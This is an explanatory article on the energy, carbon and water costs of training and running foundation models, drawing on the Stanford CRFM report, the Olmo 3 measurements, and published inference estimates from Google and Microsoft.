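# The environmental cost of foundation models and how to account for it

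## What the 2021 Stanford report proposed

Foundation models are large machine-learning models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Today's chatbots and coding assistants run on them. Building and running foundation models takes electricity, water and specialized chips, and adds to greenhouse gas emissions when that electricity comes from fossil fuels. Since the late 2010s, researchers have been trying to measure these environmental effects and work out what developers should do about them.

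Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which coined the term "foundation model", published an early framework in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). The report has more than a hundred authors, and Peter Henderson, Lauren Gillespie and Dan Jurafsky wrote its section on the environment (5.3).

Henderson and colleagues began with the life cycle of a model. In training, hundreds or thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing, may run for months on a vast body of data. Developers may then adapt the model to a new domain or distill it into a smaller one. Henderson and colleagues counted all of this as training, and a model built purely for research may go no further. Developers use other models for inference, which means running the trained model to produce an output,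 until they train a replacement and the cycle repeats. Training a model therefore has a large one-time environmental impact, while the impact of inference grows with use.

Small design choices can greatly affect emissions once a model is in service. Henderson and colleagues gave the example of a slightly more efficient translation model, which at the scale of a commercial service would avoid between 78 and 12,768 kilograms of emissions a day, depending on the electricity grid. The top of that range is about 4,660 metric tons a year. The researchers conceded that other sources of emissions may be much greater than foundation models, but they were concerned about what would happen if the models kept growing in size and popularity.

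### From electricity to emissions

Any estimate of this kind rests on a short formula:

operational emissions = energy of the computing equipment × PUE × carbon intensity

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead, and anything above that is mostly cooling and losses in power delivery. Carbon intensity is the emissions per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity. The usual unit for emissions is carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which puts all greenhouse gases on one scale according to their warming effect.

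*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) provides numbers for this calculation. Morrison and colleagues estimated, partly from measurements of GPU power, that developing Olmo 3, a family of openly released language models, used 12.3 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity. The computing equipment accounted for about 10.2 GWh and the building's overhead for the rest, based on a PUE of 1.2. At a carbon intensity of 0.332 kilograms per kWh, that comes to roughly 4,080 metric tons. Adding 172 tons of embodied emissions, which come from making the hardware and are spread over its working life, brought their total to 4,251 tons of CO2e.

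The carbon intensity in the formula can be location-based or market-based. Location-based accounting uses the average intensity of the local grid. *OLMo* (2024), the technical report on an earlier model in the same family, uses this method and warns that the result leaves out hardware manufacturing, later use of the model, water and mining. Market-based accounting credits a company for the clean power it has bought under contract. A company that bought enough wind power to match all 12.3 GWh could report market-based emissions at or near zero for that electricity, although the location-based figure would still be about 4,080 tons.

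Corporate reports also divide emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, such as those from its backup generators. Scope 2 covers emissions from the energy it buys. Scope 3 covers emissions from its suppliers and customers, including those from chip manufacturing. Electricity that a data-center operator records in Scope 2 usually falls under Scope 3 for a developer who rents the machines.

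### Mitigation, and the case against offsets

Henderson and colleagues recommended that developers first cut emissions wherever they can, then weigh the remaining environmental harm against the benefits to society, and finally report the energy, computation and carbon involved, along with whatever they did to reduce them. The recommendations were aimed at developers and large-scale deployers because one change by such a company, like switching to a more efficient model, can save as much carbon as a massive campaign among individual users.

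The easiest way to cut emissions is often to train in a region with cleaner electricity. Training doesn't have to respond to users in real time, so developers can move it relatively easily. Québec runs largely on hydroelectricity and has a very low carbon intensity, while Estonia, which relies on shale oil, had a very high one when the report was written. If the developers of Olmo 3 had used a grid with a tenth of the carbon intensity, operational emissions would have dropped from about 4,080 tons to about 410. Embodied emissions would have stayed at 172 tons, but their share of the total would have risen from 4% to about 30%. The location-based figure doesn't capture the effect on other customers, who may be pushed onto dirtier supply if the clean grid has no power to spare.

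Inference is harder to move because users of a search engine or translation service expect a reply almost at once, and distance adds delay. For these uses, developers have to save energy where the model runs. The report suggested more efficient chips and model designs, lower-precision arithmetic, and distilled models, among other measures. It also proposed that maintainers of cloud services and open-source software make the most efficient settings the default, since most people never change a default.

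*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* describes most, if not all, carbon offsets, with which a company pays for a reduction elsewhere to cancel its own emissions, as "a strictly worse solution" than not emitting. The main evidence came from studies of tree-planting campaigns, a common source of offsets. Some campaigns replace varied land with a single species, which reduces biodiversity and can lower the carbon stored in forest soil, so the offset might leave more carbon in the air than the original emission alone. Those studies concern forests and do not prove that every kind of offset fails. Avoiding emissions is still more reliable, because an offset cancels a ton of emissions only if the reduction would not have happened anyway and if it lasts.

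### The cost-benefit equation

For the emissions that remain, Henderson and colleagues posed two questions. Do the social and environmental costs of deploying the model exceed its social benefit? And would a simpler, cheaper approach bring comparable benefits? They expressed the trade-off for a model M as:

V(M) = S(M) − C(M) − E(M) − O(M)

V is the overall value of the model, and every term is in dollars. S is the model's net social benefit plus any environmental benefit, for example from better healthcare, wider access to justice or improved monitoring of ecosystems. C is the social cost of the carbon from the model's energy use, meaning the present value of the future harm from those emissions. E is the cost of the energy itself, and could include the cost of strain on the grid. O covers second-order effects. The report's examples range from the carbon and toxic waste of chip manufacturing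 to climate damage that standard estimates miss, such as emissions from thawing permafrost. The report also lists pressure on the supply of chips, while noting a lack of evidence linking machine learning to the shortage at the time.

All these terms apply to the whole life of the model, and the authors' argument about amortization depends on that. Suppose pretraining (the first, general stage of training) takes energy P, and fine-tuning the result for one task takes f. The alternative is to train a separate model from scratch for each task, at b per task. After n tasks the foundation model has used P + nf and the separate models nb, so the foundation model comes out ahead once

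n > P / (b − f)

In the report's hypothetical example, BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has to be used for about 80 tasks before it takes less energy than separate models.

The result depends on what goes into P, f and b. If P includes development compute, meaning the experiments and failed runs before the final training run, the threshold rises in proportion. A model trained from scratch may also need its own energy-intensive search for good settings, which raises b and lowers the threshold. The 80 tasks count only if somebody would otherwise have trained a separate model for each. The comparison also leaves out inference. If the foundation model uses more energy per answer than a small specialized one, every query reduces the saving, and a popular service could eliminate it. Henderson and colleagues did warn that some foundation models may never beat a given baseline,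 and that having fewer parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, does not guarantee lower energy use.

### A worked example

The Olmo 3 totals allow a rough calculation of C and E. Henderson and colleagues cited a carbon price of $105 per metric ton, in 2007 dollars, and an average US residential electricity price of $0.1376 per kWh for April 2021.

C = 4,251 tons × $105 ≈ $0.45 million

E = 12.3 million kWh × $0.1376 ≈ $1.7 million

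The two together come to about $2.1 million, which is a rough sum. It mixes dollars of different years. Data centers generally pay less than households for electricity. About $18,000 of C is the price of embodied emissions, which belong in O under the Stanford report's definitions. The sum also excludes inference after release. The choice of carbon price can change the order of magnitude, but these other issues do not.

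The social cost of carbon is an estimate of the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, including lost harvests, damage to health and flooded property. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *The Social Cost of Carbon*, the highest of four official values for a ton emitted in 2015 was $105. This value represented an unusually bad outcome, the 95th percentile of the modeled results at a 3% discount rate. The average at the same rate was $36.

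The discount rate is the annual percentage by which economists reduce the value of future harm to express it in today's money. The choice of rate matters greatly because most climate damage lies far in the future. At 3%, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $5 today; at 2% it counts as almost $14, and at 7% as 12 cents. Estimates also depend on which countries' damage they include. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), the first Trump administration counted only damage within the United States and used rates of 3% and 7%, which in one 2019 rule gave values between $1 and $8 a ton.

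EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) drew on newer science and used lower discount rates, between 1.5% and 2.5%. Its central value was higher, at $190 for a ton emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars. For emissions in 2030, the range was $140 to $380 a ton. At $190 a ton, the carbon cost of Olmo 3 is about $0.81 million, up from $0.45 million at $105 a ton. Part of that increase is inflation, since $105 in 2007 dollars is worth roughly $128 in 2020 dollars.

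| Basis of the carbon price | Price per ton | Carbon cost of Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 US rule, domestic damage only, 7% discount rate (2016 dollars) | $1 | $4,000 |
| Official average for 2015 emissions, 3% (2007 dollars) | $36 | $153,000 |
| Official high value for 2015 emissions, 3% (2007 dollars) | $105 | $446,000 |
| EPA 2023, central value for 2020 emissions, 2% (2020 dollars) | $190 | $808,000 |
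| EPA 2023, 2030 emissions, 1.5% (2020 dollars) | $380 | $1,615,000 |

The tonnage is the same in every row, and the bill varies by a factor of almost four hundred.

In 2026 the $190 figure has no official status in US federal policy. President Trump's executive order of January 20, 2025 disbanded the interagency group that had maintained the official estimates. On May 5, Clark (2025), the acting head of the White House's regulatory office, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* that the government no longer keeps a uniform estimate. He wrote that agencies should not convert emissions into money, even where case law requires them to quantify those emissions. Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* that the guidance revoked the $190 metric.

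EPA has since followed this approach in a major rule, the February 2026 repeal of its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. EPA's analysis projected 8.3 billion additional tons of CO2e by 2055 but, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), put no dollar value on the resulting climate damage. Economists outside the government still do. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* included climate damage in an estimate of what the repeal of the vehicle and power-plant standards will cost the public.

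### Objections to the equation

S is probably the largest term and certainly the hardest to measure. Leaving O aside, Olmo 3 would need about $2.1 million of net social benefit to break even on its development, or 21 cents' worth for each of ten million people. A developer can easily believe in a benefit of that size, and a critic who expects the models to spread misinformation can just as easily put S below zero. Elsewhere in the CRFM report, Bommasani and colleagues observed that the social impact of a specific system is easier to reason about than that of a foundation model, which others may adapt to unforeseen uses. Many of the uses that would make up S do not yet exist at the time of training, when the decision about size matters most.

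Henderson and colleagues anticipated part of this. They accepted that estimates of many of the terms can differ by orders of magnitude, and argued that the dollar values matter less than the existence and relative importance of each effect. Clark's memo also acknowledges great uncertainty about carbon, but concludes that agencies should therefore leave climate damage out of the monetary analysis. Leaving it out gives the same total as setting it at zero. Henderson and colleagues' position is more defensible, but it turns the equation into a checklist, which a developer cannot use to determine whether V is positive.

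Their second question, about a cheaper alternative, is more useful in practice. If two models bring roughly the same benefit, S drops out and only their costs need comparing. A model that matched Olmo 3 for half the energy and half the emissions would save about $0.85 million in electricity and $0.22 million in carbon at the authors' prices. If the larger model can do things the smaller one cannot, however, somebody still has to put a value on the difference.

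Another problem is that E and C fall on different people. The developer already pays E, directly or through the price of rented machines, and so has a strong reason to keep it low. C falls on other people, many of them not yet born, and electricity bills don't include it unless a government taxes carbon. Both terms belong in a full account of costs to society, but their sum is a misleading guide to where the developer's own incentives fall short. In the worked example, E is almost four times C, so most of the total is the cost that needs the least outside attention. Keeping the two separate would be more informative.

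A single total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. V could be positive because wealthy customers gain a great deal while poorer communities, which climate change hits harder, lose somewhat less. Henderson and colleagues raised this problem and proposed viewing V as a distribution across the population, ideally an even one. They wrote that where the benefits go to the designer and the harms to people who will never benefit, the designer should put substantially more effort into mitigation before deployment, but they set no threshold for how uneven is too uneven. The carbon price also already includes a judgment about whose losses count, as the gap between the domestic and global estimates shows.

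### Reporting

Because this weighing depends on developers sharing their figures, the third recommendation was that researchers publish energy, computation and carbon costs with their papers, and that companies publish these costs for models in service. To encourage this, Henderson and colleagues suggested green badges at academic conferences, reporting requirements for papers submitted to them, and lobbying of large deployers. They expected the figures to inform policy and help users find less carbon-intensive ways of working.

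Their recommendation specifies which quantities to report but not which activities a figure has to cover. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues put the final training runs alone at 647 tons of CO2e, less than a sixth of the 4,251 tons for the whole project. A developer could publish either number as the carbon emissions from training.

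## The footprint of building a model

### Early estimates

Disagreement about what counts as training a model goes back to the first widely known estimate of training emissions. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated that one project at Google had emitted 626,155 pounds (284 metric tons) of CO2e, about what five cars emit over their lifetimes. The project was an architecture search, in which a program tries many variants of a model to find a better design.

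Strubell and colleagues had no access to Google's records, so they worked from the published paper on the search, which reported 979 million training steps in total. Eight GPUs took 84 hours to train a full-size translation model for 300,000 steps, so at that rate the search would have taken 274,120 hours. Strubell and colleagues multiplied this by the GPUs' power draw, an average PUE of 1.58 and the average carbon intensity of US electricity.

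Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put the search's emissions at 3.2 tons, 88 times lower than Strubell and colleagues had estimated. Most of them worked at Google, and one had led the original search. To save time, the search team had tested its candidates on a small proxy task and scaled up only the best. Strubell and colleagues had assumed full-size training throughout, which made their estimate 18.7 times too high even for an average data center. Google's more efficient chips and data centers explain the remaining factor of about 4.7. The electricity grid explains almost none of the gap, since both calculations assumed emissions of about 0.43 kilograms per kWh.

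Press reports also wrongly presented the search's emissions as those of training one model. A developer runs such a search once and can reuse the resulting design many times. According to Patterson and colleagues, Google avoided 48.5 tons of emissions by using this search's design to train a single chatbot, Meena, about 15 times what the search had emitted.

The correction does not affect another part of the 2019 paper, an early count of the compute used to develop a model. Strubell and colleagues went through the logs of one of their own language models and found 4,789 training jobs over 172 days. Training the model once took 120 GPU hours, while the whole project took 239,942, about 2,000 times as many.

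*BLOOM* (2022), the paper on an open model with 176 billion parameters, widened the boundary further. Most earlier estimates covered only the electricity used in training, which for BLOOM was 433 megawatt-hours (MWh) and produced 25 tons of CO2e. The BLOOM team added 45 tons for the power the equipment drew while idle and 11 tons for making the hardware, for a total of 81 tons. They attributed only 37% of the emissions from all the project's computing to the final training run.

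### How Morrison and colleagues measured Olmo 3

The Olmo 3 study is the fullest public account of building a recent model. The Allen Institute for AI developed Olmo 3 in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each size comes in an Instruct version, which follows instructions, and a Think version, which writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

Morrison and colleagues sampled the GPUs' power draw at least several times a second during training. They multiplied the measured power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the computing equipment, then applied the PUE of 1.2 and the carbon intensity of 0.332 kilograms per kWh. Each kWh measured at the GPU therefore becomes about 2.09 kWh at the data center and 0.69 kilograms of emissions. More than half of the energy total is estimated using multipliers rather than measured.

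The factor of 1.74 is the less certain of the two. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, calculated it by multiplying 1.53 for the other parts of a server by 1.14 for equipment such as network switches. Both numbers are based on specifications for Nvidia's GB200 systems at peak load, but Olmo 3 was trained on older H100 chips. In a separate estimate for an H100 cluster, Epoch AI used 2.03, which would raise Olmo 3's estimated operational emissions by a sixth, from about 4,080 tons to 4,760.

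The table gives the GPU hours for each stage of training, including experiments, and the share that went to development. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes.

| Stage | What happens | GPU hours | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model learns to predict the next token across 6 trillion tokens of text | 4.07 million | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and long-context extension | It trains on smaller, selected data, then on longer documents | 2.48 million | 97.5% |
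| Supervised fine-tuning | It imitates example answers | 0.30 million | 92.9% |
| Preference optimization | It learns from pairs of better and worse answers | 0.07 million | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | It attempts problems that a program can check, and training reinforces what worked | 1.41 million | 92% |

The two versions share everything up to a first round of fine-tuning on reasoning examples, and then branch.

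### One project, three boundaries

The most commonly reported figure covers only pretraining. For the larger model, that would be 472 tons, a ninth of the total for the whole project.

| Boundary | Electricity | CO2e | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the 32B model | 1,423 MWh | 472 tons | 1.8 million liters |
| All final runs | 1,947 MWh | 647 tons | 2.5 million liters |
| Whole project, with hardware manufacture | about 12,300 MWh | 4,251 tons | 15.9 million liters |

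Development accounts for 2,757 tons of the difference between the last two rows, and hardware for 172. The other 675 tons come from running existing models on the Frontier supercomputer to generate synthetic training data, which emitted slightly more than all the final runs together. This is one of the rougher estimates. Morrison and colleagues assumed an average power draw for Frontier's chips, and their result matches a calculation that uses the overhead and carbon intensity of the training cluster in Texas, although Frontier is in Tennessee.

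Even the widest boundary is incomplete. The formula has no separate term for machines that sit idle between jobs, although idle machines accounted for the largest share of BLOOM's 81 tons.

### Why development took most of the computing

Excluding data generation, development used 6.85 million of the 8.34 million GPU hours, or 82%. In a 2025 study of earlier models, Morrison and others had found about 50%. They attribute the rise to the number of training stages. Each stage has its own data and settings, and the team has to test many combinations before a final run. Olmo 3 had at least six major cycles of experiments, compared with one for a project with only pretraining.

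The later stages have the highest development shares because their final runs are so short. But about three quarters of all development hours went to pretraining, mid-training and data mixing. Mid-training best supports the paper's explanation, since its final runs, together with the long-context runs, took 62,000 GPU hours, while the experiments behind them took 2.4 million.

It is debatable whether all of this should be attributed to Olmo 3. Patterson and colleagues compared an architecture search to the simulations used to design an efficient light bulb, and argued against attributing the simulations' full footprint to each bulb. Some of the Olmo 3 experiments will likewise help with later models, including other people's, since the institute publishes its work. But Olmo 3 also benefited from experiments on its predecessors that are not included in the 4,251 tons. Counting each project's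 own experiments toward its footprint is a reasonable convention, and a total for the whole organization would avoid the need to divide emissions between models. If development is left out altogether, no model's footprint includes those emissions.

### The extra energy for reasoning

Post-training, the stages after the shared base model, used 98,464 kWh for the 32B Think model, about 17 times the 5,659 kWh used for the 32B Instruct model. Nearly all of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model must generate complete attempts at a problem before it can learn from them. The Think model's attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, with a maximum of 32,768. Reinforcement learning processed about 18.7 billion tokens for Think and 564 million for Instruct.

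Generating the attempts that the Think model learned from used 87% of the model's post-training energy. The GPUs doing this ran near full power, at about 600 watts. The GPUs that updated the model drew only 130 to 220 watts because they spent about three quarters of their time waiting for new attempts.

The factor of 17 also depends on which training stages are counted. It excludes the fine-tuning on reasoning examples, which both versions share. Adding that stage to both sides reduces the ratio to about 4. Counting the final runs from the start of pretraining, the Think model took only 6% more energy than the Instruct model. The factor of 17 also comes from a single pair of models, and the ratio for the 7B pair was 1.8. Reasoning training is energy-intensive compared with other post-training, but in Olmo 3 it added little to the total energy of the final runs. It added more through experiments,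 since reinforcement learning took 17% of all GPU hours once development is included.

### Water and hardware

Many data centers evaporate water for cooling, and most of the power plants that supply them consume water to generate electricity. The Texas cluster recirculates its cooling water in a closed loop, so Morrison and colleagues set cooling consumption to zero. For the power plants they used 1.29 liters per kWh, which gives about 15.85 million of the 15.89 million liters. Chip manufacturing accounts for the remaining 40,000. In places they attribute the whole total to power generation, which is nearly correct. The zero for cooling is better established for the Texas cluster than for Frontier, because the data-generation figure reuses the Texas water factors.

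Epoch AI uses 1.8 liters of water per kWh as the average for data centers. At that rate, an evaporative cooling system would have added about 22 million liters and more than doubled the total for the same models.

Morrison and colleagues conclude that policy on water should target cooling systems and power plants rather than the characteristics of AI workloads. They are right that the same training run can use very different amounts of water at two sites. But as they also point out, once a site is running, its water use is proportional to its electricity use, so a team that halved its failed experiments at the Texas cluster would also halve the water used for them.

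The 172 tons of embodied emissions are a rough estimate because Morrison and colleagues had no manufacturing data from the chipmakers. They assigned 0.013 kilograms of CO2e to each GPU hour by spreading an assumed footprint over four years of use, then applied that rate to 13.2 million hours on two quite different kinds of chip. Retiring the hardware after two years would double the rate. That would barely change the Olmo 3 total, but hardware matters more for BLOOM, which trained on France's cleaner electricity and had embodied emissions almost half as large as those from the electricity for its training run.

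### Frontier companies

Olmo 3 is small by the standards of the leading companies, so its 82% might not apply to them. An independent analysis for Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), estimates that final runs took 9.6% of spending on research computing at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax, both Chinese companies, disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the amount of computation, the likely efficiency of the chips and the price of renting them.

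These estimates are very uncertain. Much of MiniMax's share comes from a single video model that may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train, and without that model family the share falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu also measured spending rather than energy. That makes little difference for Olmo 3, where development took 82.2% of GPU hours and 80.9% of GPU energy. But the companies' research budgets include basic research and unreleased models, so their figures are less comparable to Olmo 3's than they appear.

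The figures are also becoming outdated. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Nobody outside these companies knows whether the share for final runs stayed the same as spending grew. Still, three companies of very different sizes all used most of their research computing for something other than final runs, which is decent evidence that the Olmo 3 pattern is not unique to a nonprofit institute.

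Epoch AI has published an estimate, with its full method, of the energy used in a single frontier training run, that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The estimate assumes 246 million GPU hours, with chips drawing an average of three quarters of their 700-watt maximum. Multiplying by 2.03 for other equipment and by a PUE of 1.2 gives about 310 GWh, roughly 160 times the energy of the final runs of Olmo 3. Natural gas powered the site, and at its carbon intensity, emissions come to about 154,000 tons. Epoch AI based the GPU hours on vague public statements by xAI and a guess about how far the company had scaled up from Grok 3.

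Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 72,816 tons for the same model, less than half as much, even though its analysis draws partly on Epoch AI's data. Estimates for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, differ even more. Stanford HAI gives 5,184 tons, while *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) gives about 15,000. The latter also estimated 220 tons for BLOOM, against published figures of 50 to 80. The developers' own data exposed this error, which came from wrong assumptions about where the model had trained and on what electricity.

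No such check exists for many newer models. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi, 2026) notes that frontier companies have not disclosed the full training compute, energy use or emissions of several recent models. Stanford HAI found no power data for many of the newest models. But Meta has published electricity and carbon figures for its Llama models, and Google has published a single emissions total for pretraining its open Gemma models. Morrison and colleagues found that both companies' figures cover only the final runs, which leaves out the kind of experiments that accounted for most of Olmo 3's footprint.

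## The footprint of answering a prompt

Users may send a popular model billions of prompts a day. In 2023 the researcher Alex de Vries (now de Vries-Gao) estimated that one ChatGPT prompt used about 3 watt-hours (Wh). In 2025 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI published figures of 0.24 to 0.34 Wh for an ordinary prompt. Smaller models and better chips account for part of the drop. Much of the rest comes from differences in method, which can make two figures for the same model differ by more than a factor of ten.

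### Batching, boundaries and length

Batching means serving many prompts at once. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and with a single user it spends most of its time waiting for that data. With a batch, each read produces a token for every user and takes little extra power.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured how load affects the energy use of a two-GPU server running Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. When they raised the load from 1 to 16 requests a second, the server's power rose by 16% while its output nearly quadrupled, so energy per token fell by a factor of 3.2, to 0.92 joules. Even the lighter load involved some batching. When the server worked through math problems one at a time, it used about 30 joules per token, 32 times as much as at 16 requests a second.

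Many published figures, including the BLOOM team's figure of about 4 Wh per prompt, come from tests without batching. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) lists two benchmark results for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, of 1.72 Wh and 0.04 Wh, both counting only the GPUs. The 1.72 Wh benchmark processes one prompt at a time to compare models on equal terms, while the other batches prompts as a commercial service would. The higher figure is also a mean and the lower one a median. Oviedo and colleagues consider de Vries's figure of 3 Wh outdated, partly because it assumes no batching.

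The measurement boundary affects the energy figure less than batching does, but the effect is still large. In tests by Luo and colleagues, the GPUs drew only 55–59% of the server's power, so measuring only the GPUs would have missed more than two fifths of the server's energy use, even before counting cooling.

Longer answers take more energy because the model generates them token by token. On competition math problems, switching on Qwen's reasoning mode raised the average output from 5,991 tokens to 10,506. The energy per token hardly changed, so the energy per problem rose from about 50 Wh to about 87 Wh.

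### Google's measurement of Gemini

In August 2025 Google published the first measurements by a major AI company of its own chatbot in service. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, began by identifying every model behind the Gemini app, including the small ones that classify and route prompts. They recorded the power drawn by the machines assigned to those models, separated active time from idle time, added data-center overhead using the PUE, and divided by the number of prompts. For the median text prompt in May 2025, they got:

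| Component | Energy |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 Wh |
| Processors and memory in the same machines | 0.06 Wh |
| Idle machines kept ready for surges and failures | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 Wh |
| Total | 0.24 Wh |

This boundary leaves out training, data storage, outside networks and the user's own device.

Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a figure of 0.10 Wh using the usual benchmark practice. Counting only the AI chips lowers the figure from 0.24 Wh to 0.14 Wh, and including only the most efficient tenth of Google's data centers lowers it to 0.10 Wh. The boundary therefore explains only part of the 2.4-fold gap, which they present as a reason to standardize boundaries. In the blog post *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, Vahdat and Dean (2025) called the narrower calculation "an optimistic scenario at best".

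The 0.24 Wh is also an unusual kind of median, because it comes from ranking models rather than individual prompts. Elsworth and colleagues calculated each model's average energy per prompt, ranked the models by that average, and counted up the ranking until they had covered half of all prompts. The published median is the average for the model they had reached.

Prompts sent to heavier models therefore have almost no effect on the result. Suppose that 60% of prompts go to a small model at 0.24 Wh, 30% to a larger one at 1 Wh and 10% to a reasoning model at 10 Wh. The median by Google's method is 0.24 Wh, while the mean is 1.44 Wh, six times as high. If the reasoning model's consumption doubled, the mean would rise to 2.44 Wh and the median would stay at 0.24 Wh. These shares are invented, because Google has published neither the real shares nor the mean.

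Google chose the median because a few very long prompts, and a few models with little traffic, would pull the mean away from the footprint of a typical user's prompt. The median is sensible for telling users about a typical prompt, but multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts doesn't give Gemini's total energy consumption.

Google used the same method to claim that energy per median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in a year. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to fuller use of the machines. But moving most users to a smaller default model would count as a gain under this method, even if no individual model had become more efficient.

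### Carbon and water for one Gemini prompt

Elsworth and colleagues report 0.03 grams of CO2e per prompt, using market-based accounting, which credits Google for the clean power it buys. They also print the location-based carbon intensity of Google's electricity for 2024, so a reader can calculate both versions:

market-based: 0.24 Wh × 94 g per kWh ≈ 0.023 g

location-based: 0.24 Wh × 345 g per kWh ≈ 0.083 g

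Hardware manufacturing and Google's direct emissions together add 0.010 g to each estimate. The totals are 0.033 g and 0.093 g, so the accounting method alone changes the result by a factor of 2.8.

The choice of accounting method also changes the trend. Google says that total emissions per median prompt fell by a factor of 44 in a year, and emissions from electricity by a factor of 47. Part of that came from a 30% drop in the market-based carbon intensity, from 135 to 94 g per kWh. The location-based intensity fell only from 366 to 345 g per kWh, so by that method emissions from electricity fell by a factor of about 35. Most of the reduction appears under either method because it came from using less energy.

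Google reports that it uses 0.26 milliliters of water per prompt, about five drops. This covers cooling at the data center, at 1.15 liters per kWh, but not the water that power plants consume. Morrison and colleagues used a rate of 1.29 liters per kWh for power plants in Texas. At that rate, generating the 0.24 Wh for a prompt takes another 0.31 mL, for a total of 0.57 mL. This is only a rough estimate because Google's data centers draw on many grids.

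In Calma's article *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops*, two researchers whose earlier work Google had cited criticized these choices. Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, said Google was "hiding the critical information", and de Vries-Gao said the water figure showed only the tip of the iceberg. Both wanted Google to report the location-based carbon figure as well, in line with the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the main international standard for corporate emissions. Ren also faulted Google for comparing its median with other people's averages and not disclosing how many words or tokens the median prompt contains.

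Google says its boundary is whatever it has operational control over. Power plants fall outside that boundary, but Elsworth and colleagues count the plants' carbon emissions, so the boundary does not explain why they leave out the plants' water use. They say they followed the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's market-based standard for carbon. Google told Calma it was open to peer review and declined to answer her other questions on the record.

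The critics are right about the omissions, but these don't explain most of the gap between Google's water figure and earlier ones. Ren and his colleagues had estimated that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, used 10 to 50 mL for a medium-length answer. Ren objects that this range includes power-plant water while Google's figure does not, but adding that water only doubles Google's figure. The model's age and the treatment of hydroelectric dams explain some of the rest. Masley writes in *I might have found the specific way* that the estimate for Washington State would drop from 47.5 mL to about 5.5 mL if it excluded evaporation from dammed lakes, most of which would happen even without data centers.

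### Microsoft's model

Oviedo and colleagues, who all work for Microsoft, did not meter a commercial service. They calculated what large open models would use on well-run servers, each with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips in most cases. Their formula, slightly simplified, is:

energy per query (Wh) = PUE × P × L / (3.6 × T)

P is the server's power in kilowatts, L is the number of tokens in the answer, and T is the number of tokens per second that the server generates for all its users together. Dividing by 3.6 converts kilojoules to watt-hours. With a server that draws 7.14 kW, a PUE of 1.2 and an illustrative throughput of 2,300 tokens per second, a 300-token answer takes 0.31 Wh. Batching reduces the energy per answer by raising T. At a tenth of that throughput and the same power, the same answer would take 3.1 Wh, close to the 2023 estimate.

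Because answer length, power and PUE vary in practice, Oviedo and colleagues drew 10,000 random combinations of them. For three models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median was 0.31 Wh per query, with half of the results between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. They then simulated longer answers, like those reasoning models produce, with a median of 5,000 output tokens, about 15 times the ordinary length. The median energy rose to 3.91 Wh per query.

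At this rate, a billion ordinary queries a day would need about 0.7 gigawatt-hours (GWh). ChatGPT alone was handling about 2.5 billion queries a day in July 2025. Multiplying a billion by the median gives only 0.31 GWh. Oviedo and colleagues add 31% for uneven demand, spare servers and networking, which brings it to 0.41 GWh. The rest of the difference is because the mean is higher than the median. Their total implies a mean of about 0.56 Wh per query, 1.8 times the median, even with long queries excluded.

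If a tenth of the queries are long, the daily total rises to 1.7 GWh, and that tenth uses about 60% of the energy. Oviedo and colleagues expect improvements in models, software and hardware to bring the total back down to 0.8 GWh. They also warn that reducing the energy per query may lead people to make more queries.

The estimates for long queries are much less certain than those for short ones. The formula assumes constant throughput beyond 4,000 tokens, but real systems slow down as the text grows, so 3.91 Wh is probably too low. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites an outside estimate of 33.8 Wh for a prompt to OpenAI's GPT-5 with 10,000 tokens of input and only 1,500 of output.

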